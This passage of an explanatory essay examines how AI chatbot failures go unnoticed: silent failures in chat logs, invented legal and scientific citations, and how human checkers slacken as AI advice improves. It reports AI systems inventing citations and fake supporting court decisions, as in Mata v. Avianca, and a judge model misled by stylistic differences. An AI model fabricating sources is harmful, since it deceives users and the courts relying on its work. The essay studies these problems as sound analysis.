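The ranking changed in the revised version, which used 100,000 conversations and a different labelling method. Users walking away became the most common pattern, but annotators who had only the transcript barely agreed on which conversations fitted it, with a kappa of 0.16.

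Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a user can run the code and see it break. Answers to the wrong question were associated with creative writing, where users have no equivalent way to check the output.

### What a user's silence can show

In 63.5% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the transcript couldn't include a complaint about the answer. Counting only longer conversations lowers the invisible share of failures from 78% to 54.7%, or from 79% to 50% in the revised version.

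If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, all 6,582 visible failures came from longer conversations, where they make up 45.3% of failures. Longer conversations therefore had about 14,500 failures, of which about 7,900 were invisible. The remaining 15,100 or so, roughly two-thirds of all invisible failures, came from one-message conversations.

Some of those people probably believed a wrong answer. Others may have spotted the problem and fixed it themselves, or tried again in a new chat. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. Anyone reading each transcript separately would miss this evidence that the user was unhappy with the first attempt.

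Asking users directly gives a better idea of what they noticed. For *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with each student's purpose and account of how it went. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but 23.1% of the conversations had failed by the students' own accounts. Most of those failures were recognisable only with the student's note. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript pointed to a failure, but the student noted that the answers weren't accurate "about 10% of the time".

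The students had noticed at least part of what went wrong in all these cases, so a user can easily catch an error without complaining about it in the conversation. The study can't count errors that the students missed, and the students chose which conversations to submit. Still, it gives good reason to read the 78% as the share of failures that developers would miss if they relied on complaints. The share that fooled users is unknown and could be much smaller.

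### Complaints as a way to find errors

Users do object fairly often when they continue a conversation. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. They counted rewording a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback, so the negative category covers much more than outright complaints.

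This feedback is harder to find automatically. With Liu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 35.9% of it in full conversations, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

Private dissatisfaction is harder still to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could tell from a user's next message that the previous ChatGPT reply had dissatisfied them. The 824 messages came from people who had themselves marked which replies dissatisfied them. The score summarises what share of the program's flags are correct as it flags more messages. Random flagging would score 17.8%, and the best method scored about 33%.

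Complaints also tend to concern faults that users can see. *UXBench Pro* (2026) is a benchmark built from cases of user dissatisfaction. Excessive length, misunderstood intent and incomplete work account for 63.8% of its cases, and factual errors for only 6.8%. Users try to recover from the problem in 39.7% of cases but complain explicitly in only 11.5%. Users who don't know that a fact is wrong have no reason to be dissatisfied with it, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence of factual accuracy.

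When users do complain, they often provide information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) had two models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. Some answers came from real chats, and for these the researchers left out feedback that only expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan. They made the rest by planting errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition.

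A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't, so a reliable judge should always pick the one made with feedback.

| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
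| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |

When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original more than 96% of the time, so it could recognise the errors. It did much worse when comparing two full revisions that also differed in wording and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback included proportionally more style changes, and they think these swayed the judge.

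The results for real chats are less certain. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on real chats it agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The judging model also checked whether the revision addressed the user's feedback, which favours a revising model that has seen that feedback.

The planted errors alone cast doubt on the WildChat labels. The labelling model can use a user's objection to find a failure, but it probably misses some failures when the user is silent. The true rate of silent failure could therefore be higher than 14%, even if many silent users weren't fooled.

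### Answering without asking

Many failures begin with a request that leaves something out. In another WildChat example, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for leading the first meeting of a school's professional learning community, a group of teachers who work together to improve their teaching. The model exceeded the word limit and wrote generic directions, with an icebreaker and some guidelines, without asking which subject or year group the teachers taught. Potts and Sudhof found no gap in the model's knowledge, so asking a question might have been enough for it to produce something useful.

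Shaikh and colleagues found that assistants in WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. Users directly corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns.

A low rate of clarification isn't necessarily a fault. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns, but users corrected them in 3%. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that asking at the right moment matters more than how often the assistant asks. Relative to their users, the human assistants also asked many more follow-up questions than the models did.

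Training may discourage models from asking clarifying questions. When raters compare single replies, they see a complete answer beside a question that has not yet helped the user. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes training models on judgments that also consider the next turn. These models performed better than models trained on the usual single-turn judgments, and could learn when a question was worth asking.

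But asking clarifying questions can make users less likely to catch the errors that remain. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people. Participants who first answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but spent less time checking the reply. They also accepted more replies unchanged, including wrong ones. A developer who adds such questions could therefore reduce both p and q.

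### Would better models fix these failures?

Potts and Sudhof distinguished failures caused by a lack of ability from "interactional" failures, which come from how the model handles the conversation. Judging from old transcripts, they estimated that 94% of the interactional failures would persist with a more capable model. The analysis of the teacher's case, for example, attributed the generic answer to habits learned in training and concluded that a better model would probably do the same.

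In a more direct test in the revised version, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. The estimate that 94% of interactional failures would persist therefore looks much too pessimistic, unless those failures made up no more than about a quarter of the original ones.

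The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Opus 4.6 made the final judgments and two of the four models were Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The original replies' failure rate is more than twice the 18% in the first version, which used a different sample and labelling method, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how often ChatGPT failed its users.

Off-topic replies disappeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it still answered without seeking needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5%. It gave more than the user wanted in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The labels for these last two failures are especially unreliable, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.10.

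The revised version also reports that most of the newer models' failures remained invisible. That result means little, because users never saw the new replies and so could not object to them.

### Newer chat logs

A follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used real conversations up to July 2025, the newest of them with GPT-4.1-mini. It used models to label about 27,000 WildChat transcripts for failures and for the user's skill with AI. The main results leave out two large clusters of near-identical chats.

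| User's skill | Conversations with a failure | Share of failures that were invisible | Invisible failures, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 64% | 22.1% | 14% |
| Lowest | 24% | 85.6% | 21% |

The most skilled users had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but they objected to most of the failures. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows a much smaller difference between the groups. A developer who judged quality by complaints would think the system served beginners far better than experts, even though beginners had more silent failures.

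The comparison is partly circular, because the model rated users' skill from the same transcripts. It counted refining an answer over several turns as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of less skill. A user who objected to a mistake could therefore raise their skill rating and make the failure visible with the same message.

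## Invented citations in court filings and published reports

Models invent citations for much the same reason that they invent birthdays. Chat users often have no way of knowing that an answer is wrong, but anyone can look up whether a cited court case or article exists. Many people still file or publish invented citations without checking.

### The main database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, runs the main public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

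Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people who represented themselves.

Opposing lawyers often notice the fake cases and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why their side hadn't raised the errors.

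### From ChatGPT to a fine

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for their response because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations.

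The airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

People don't always check their citations after being caught. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a later New York mortgage appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer spotted six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's side blamed citation and formatting errors, and cited more fake cases in the same response. In its next brief, it admitted "a serious error" and added still more. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

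### Why the count is not a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, what share of those contain invented material, and how often somebody catches it and a court mentions it. Charlotin logged 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026, which could be 94% of 400 faulty filings or 9% of 4,000.

The legal software company Clio, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, compares the known US cases with roughly 200 million filings, which makes the problem look tiny. Clio acknowledges that this comparison leaves out errors nobody caught and includes filings written without AI. Charlotin also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, which may be right, but we can't tell from the database.

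Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. But the errors may also have become harder to catch. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) cites a US appeals court's statement in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law.

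Some cases also seem to enter the database late. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 700 for that period, so the most recent counts may still rise.

### Tests of chatbots and legal research tools

Researchers can measure how often models invent citations by giving them fixed tasks and checking every citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the free default. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or the reference led to a case with a different name.

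GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o version, from 2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented 6.57%. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 invented ones on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to verify. These results cast some doubt on whether better models explain the falling court count, although the test included no models from 2026.

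Legal research tools search real documents before they answer, but they still hallucinate. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate and answered 42% of queries accurately, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. In one answer, the tool relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. These hallucination rates are per answer and include false claims about real law, so they can't be compared directly with the per-citation rates above.

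### Audits of scientific references

The largest audits cover scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references have no match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the unmatched share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), to 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive.

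Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits disagree widely. In PubMed Central, which both audits used, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references were invented. That is roughly one for every seven papers, since papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each. The *Lancet* figures imply about one-fortieth as many. Topaz and colleagues excluded references without an identifier, and they checked whether the errors they found were genuine but not how many they had missed, as Practical Neurology notes, so their figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao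 and colleagues' estimate could be too high if real references that databases don't list also became more common after 2022.

An audit can also go badly wrong. In November 2026, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter retracted a figure reported that January, that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. İlter's software had read the references from PDF files and often garbled valid identifiers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 invented references among 9,012. None was among the 939 citations the first audit had flagged.

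| Study | What the researchers checked | Date of the material | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Over 8,000 case citations by ChatGPT models | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 1.23% to about 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives | August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million biomedical references | January 2023 to February 2026 | 0.004% |
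| İlter | 9,012 references in AI survey papers | September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14% |

Invented citations are much rarer in published papers than in chatbot output, partly because authors find many references themselves and may remove some of the fakes.

### Citation errors that people make

People made citation errors long before language models. Liu and colleagues ran their own checking program on court briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had missed. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276, and another misquoted "of" as "over". Wholly invented cases were rare, but Liu and colleagues cite one from 2009.

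A typing error usually leaves enough correct detail to find the source, so *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, treats a missing author or venue as an ordinary error. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if some details are demonstrably false and repeated searches find no matching publication. Counts of typing errors and invented references can't show whether AI has made citations less trustworthy overall, because they leave out a more serious human mistake, citing a real source for something it doesn't say.

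### Why a cheap check misses so many

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. These figures imply catch rates of about 21% and 15%. ArXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, so they probably stopped many of the papers with invented references because of other faults.

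Specialist reviewers also miss invented references. Fortune (2026) reported that hundreds of invented references, in at least 53 papers, had passed review at the AI conference NeurIPS, where each paper had three or more reviewers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

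Finding an invented reference may take a long time, even though looking up each reference is quick. If 0.27% of references are invented, a reviewer would have to look up about 370 to find one, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

Software can do the lookups, but current tools raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones. At the same rates, if 27 of 10,000 references (0.27%) were invented, it would catch about 26 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. The test used only three documents, and some false alarms came from misreading PDFs, so the rates could be quite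 different on other documents.

### Estimating what two checkers missed

Two people who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second person found 20 of the first person's 40, or 50%. If that person's catch rate is 50% for all the errors, the 30 they found are half of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

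Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 of the 60 escaped both.

This assumes that the second person is as likely to find an error the first person found as one the first person missed. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 errors, of which 60 are invented cases and 40 are real cases that don't support the argument. If both people only check whether each case exists, they could still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common. They would again estimate a total of 60 and think they had missed 10, when they had actually missed 50.

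Smaller differences in difficulty have the same effect. Both people tend to find the easy errors, which increases the overlap, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a lower estimate of the total. The estimate can also be too high if the two people find few of the same errors, for example because one only looks up cases and the other only reads them.

Badalova and Mayr's results show how this could happen with real tools. CheckIfExist caught 31 of the 33 faulty references and RefChecker caught 32. If CheckIfExist also missed the one that RefChecker missed, the overlap was 31. The estimated total would then be 31 × 32 / 31 = 32, which implies that the tools together caught every faulty reference, even though both would have missed one.

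An opposing lawyer and a judge can serve as the two checkers only if neither sees the other's findings. A judge who has read the lawyer's list of fake cases will probably confirm most of it, so the overlap will be large and the estimate of the total too low. Somebody also has to remove false alarms before counting.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A lookup can show that a source doesn't exist, but checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sort legal citation errors by what a checker needs to detect them. They planted most of the errors in real briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web to look for them.

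| Error | What the checker needs | Catch rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with official page numbers | 18.2% |

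Free databases often lack official page numbers, which explains the last result. The 84% for unsupported claims is encouraging, but the overall scores imply that slightly more than half of GPT-5's flags were mistaken. Planted misstatements may also be easier to spot than subtle exaggerations in real briefs.

A 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG on how companies around the world were using AI agents contained many unsupported claims. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations, examined the report's 45 references in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026. It judged five accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace.

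GPTZero then compared 33 sources with the claims they were meant to support and found that 12 fully supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 with wrong details. A reviewer who only looked up the references would therefore have approved four that did not fully support their claims and rejected 11 that did.

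One accurate reference led to an article about the bank UBS that didn't describe AI agents. Another source mentioned "agents", but they were people. The report also cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway for claims about AI agents, although the release didn't mention AI.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, it marked one source as only partly supporting a claim because a human researcher was unlikely to have chosen it. But the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. The extent of KPMG's AI use is still unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

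KPMG withdrew the report (Tech Edition, *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*). It had been public for more than seven months when GPTZero published its findings, and trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had already covered it.

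## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

Reviewers often don't check citations, even though looking one up is quick. This may be because people check less when a system is usually right. Psychologists call this automation complacency and studied it in simulated cockpits long before language models existed.

### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. They knew the computer would miss some malfunctions and that they had to catch those themselves.

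Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels.

People whose computer alternated between levels of reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People whose computer stayed at one level did significantly worse from the second block onwards, including in the last 20 minutes, when the computer caught nothing. The two constant groups did not differ significantly from each other, though with 24 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. The catch rate therefore depended on whether reliability varied, but not measurably on how high it was.

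*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern in 40 people, with a large gap after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. So people in these experiments became complacent only when other work competed for their attention, as it usually does for someone who reviews AI output between other duties.

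A later experiment measured how often people with an aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. In it, 80 students responded to 100 events on a similar display. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

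On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They did better overall than students without it, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7, because they gained more on the 88 events where the aid was right than they lost on the other 12. An aid can therefore improve the finished work even if it makes people much worse at catching its errors.

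### Dell'Acqua's experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested whether people check a better system less than a worse one. Skitka's study couldn't show this because it compared an aid with no aid. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

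Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a known right answer. Recruiters received either no advice or advice that was perfect, 85% accurate or 75% accurate. The imperfect advice came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study.

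The instructions stated how accurate the advice was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned advice, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, for which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, but reports consistent results when they are included.

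In the table, each figure for recruiters with advice is the average for recruiters without advice plus Dell'Acqua's estimated difference. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so a confident right decision earns 10 and a confident wrong one earns 1.

| Advice | Right decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
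| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% advice were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% advice, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the advice made no difference). On the score that includes confidence, p was 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusted for. The main finding, that better advice led to worse judgments, therefore depends on a borderline result for one of the two main measures.

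Both groups did better on average than recruiters without advice, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the 75% advice. Some retellings get this wrong, including Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters whose advice was 75% accurate spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those whose advice was 85% accurate. The 85% group took about as long as recruiters with no advice, so the less accurate advice seems to have slowed people down, and the title's image of people falling asleep doesn't quite fit. The 75% group did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

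### Recruiters compared with the advice alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that a company could also have followed the advice without employing recruiters. With the better algorithm, 85% of decisions would then have been right, compared with about 74% when recruiters could overrule it. With the worse algorithm, accuracy was about 75% with or without recruiters. Collins concludes that the recruiters weren't "asleep enough", and would remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one.

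The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the recruiters caught wrong advice. They agreed with the 85% advice in 73.9% of decisions and with the 75% advice in 53.1%. A decision is right if the recruiter accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. If f is the share of decisions that agree with the advice, w the share of advice that is wrong, and x the share of decisions that accept wrong advice, then

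share of right decisions = (f − x) + (w − x).

Solving for x gives the breakdown below.

| Share of all decisions | 75% advice | 85% advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 52% | 67% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 24% | 8% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 1% | 7% |
| Rejected right advice | 23% | 18% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 22% |

By this estimate, recruiters given the better advice caught a much smaller share of its errors, but they also rejected correct advice less often. These two differences almost cancelled out. In both groups, most wrong decisions came from rejecting correct advice, and more vigilance could have led to more of these rejections.

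The 95% is hard to take literally, because recruiters without advice got 28% of decisions wrong and the algorithms' mistakes were supposedly on close calls. If recruiters had ignored the 75%-accurate advice and made unrelated mistakes, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, more than the 53% that Dell'Acqua reports. The true gap in catch rates could therefore be smaller than the one in the table. The needless rejections are more certain. Recruiters rejected the 85%-accurate advice in 26% of decisions, but only 15% of it was wrong, so they rejected correct advice in at least 11% of all decisions.

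### Would the result replicate?

Dell'Acqua also described the tools differently, telling recruiters that the 85% accurate tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% accurate tool had performed "well" and made "some". Collins argues that these words, rather than the percentages, may have changed people's behaviour. If so, a company might keep its staff alert by describing a good system more modestly.

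Collins called for a replication that varied the wording and accuracy separately. He expected the difference in accuracy to disappear but thought the difference in time was more likely to hold up. His expectations seem about right given the p-values. Dell'Acqua also reports that the advantage of the 75% advice came mainly from experienced recruiters, but the estimates for these smaller groups are even less precise.

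A newer experiment supports the idea that good advice reduces effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people who checked facts online with the help of an AI's predictions put in less effort when the AI was confident. The participants also gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident about their own information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently also checked less and trusted the AI too little, but the newer experiment isn't a replication of that study, because its AI's confidence varied from case to case.

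### A simple model of checking effort

Economists have asked how much a sensible person would check if checking takes effort. Yin and colleagues use a model in which a checker chooses an effort, e, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, e is also the catch rate, the probability of catching an error. Effort lowers the checker's payoff by e²/2, so each equal increase in effort lowers it by more than the last. The employer pays R for each correct output.

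With an undetected error rate of p(1 − e), the checker expects to gain

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at a rate of Rp and costs at a rate of e. The checker does best where the two are equal:

e = Rp,

up to a maximum of 1. The undetected error rate is then p(1 − Rp).

With R = 2, a correct output pays four times what a perfect check costs. The results are as follows.

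| Error rate, p | Effort and catch rate, 2p | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 35% | 70% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% |

The most errors get through when the system is moderately reliable. Cutting its error rate from 45% to 25% nearly triples the errors that get through, because the checker's effort falls faster than the error rate. Further improvement reduces them, but the error rate has to fall below 5% before the finished work contains fewer errors than it did at 45%.

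The most errors reach the finished work when the AI's error rate is 1/(2R), so the worst error rate depends on pay. With R = 10, the worst rate is 5%, though fewer errors get through at that rate than at the worst rate for R = 2. Two systems leave the same share of errors in the finished work when their error rates add up to 1/R. Dell'Acqua's two algorithms were wrong 25% and 15% of the time, so switching to the more accurate one makes the finished work worse only if R is above 2.5.

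The checker gains from a better system even when the finished work gets worse. With R = 2, the checker's pay minus the cost of effort rises from about 1.5 at p = 45% to 1.6 at 25% and 1.9 at 5%. An employer who makes a fixed profit on each correct output earns less at p = 25% than at 45%.

Lijo's model, described earlier, gave a milder result, in which a better system neither reduced nor increased the errors left in the finished work. In that model, another minute of checking is worth less once the checker has removed most of the errors, whereas here extra effort is worth Rp however much the checker has already done. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the task, and this affects whether a better system can do harm.

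### What the model assumes

This model assumes that the checker knows the error rate, cares only about pay and effort, and puts the same effort into every output. It also assumes that the checker repairs every error they catch and never spoils a correct output. Real checkers may take pride in their work or fear being blamed for a mistake, which would keep effort up when p is low. The recruiters' needless rejections show that the assumption that checkers never spoil a correct output can fail badly.

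Dell'Acqua's own model similarly predicts mistakes only when advice is somewhere between useless and perfect, because people check everything when advice is useless and don't need to check when it is perfect. It has a similar weakness too, because it assumes that a person who makes the effort always decides correctly. But the unaided recruiters were right 72% of the time, so putting more effort into second-guessing an algorithm that is right 85% of the time might well have lowered their accuracy.

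The number of undetected errors also depends on what the checker believes about the system. If p is 25% but the checker believes it is 5%, effort falls from 50% to 10%, and undetected errors rise from 12.5% to 22.5%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models mistaken beliefs of this kind. In the model, a worker with limited time can use the time a better AI saves to take on more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, better AI always increases total successful output, even though each project gets less attention. If the worker overrates the AI, better AI can reduce the total over some range. If the worker underrates it, the total still rises, but more slowly.

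The table above ignores what people do with the time they save, and Qi and Wang's result helps correct for that. A checker who lets through more errors per hundred outputs may still produce more correct work in a day. That tradeoff is worthwhile for product descriptions, for example, but not where a single error has serious consequences.

Effort may also change less smoothly than e = Rp suggests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker's choice of what to delegate and how much to verify, and finds that tiny differences can abruptly change the best way of working.

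None of these models fully explains the cockpit experiments. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was, which should have made them check more than necessary, but they still missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants responded to changes in reliability, but its level had no detectable effect on them. Attention seems to lapse for reasons other than a calculation about pay, so higher pay may not be enough to restore it.

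### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

If the calculation does matter, an employer might pay more for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes extremely expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

In the simple model, the employer has to set R = e/p to get effort e. The table shows the pay needed for a catch rate of 50%.

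| Error rate, p | Pay needed per correct output |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort costs the checker only 0.125 per output in every row, so at an error rate of 1% the employer pays about 400 times the cost of the work. Almost all of that money goes to the checker for outputs that were correct anyway, because careful checking changes the result less than 1% of the time.

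Yin and colleagues prove a general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the checker is risk-neutral (cares only about average pay), then sustaining a given level of effort requires expected pay of at least C/p per output, where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. Spot checks don't lower this minimum, because an employer who inspects only one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct one to give the same incentive.

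The theorem assumes pay never falls below zero. With p = 1%, a fine of 50 for each undetected error would produce the same effort, and the checker would lose only 0.25 per output on average. Few employees would accept that risk, and many could not pay the fine.

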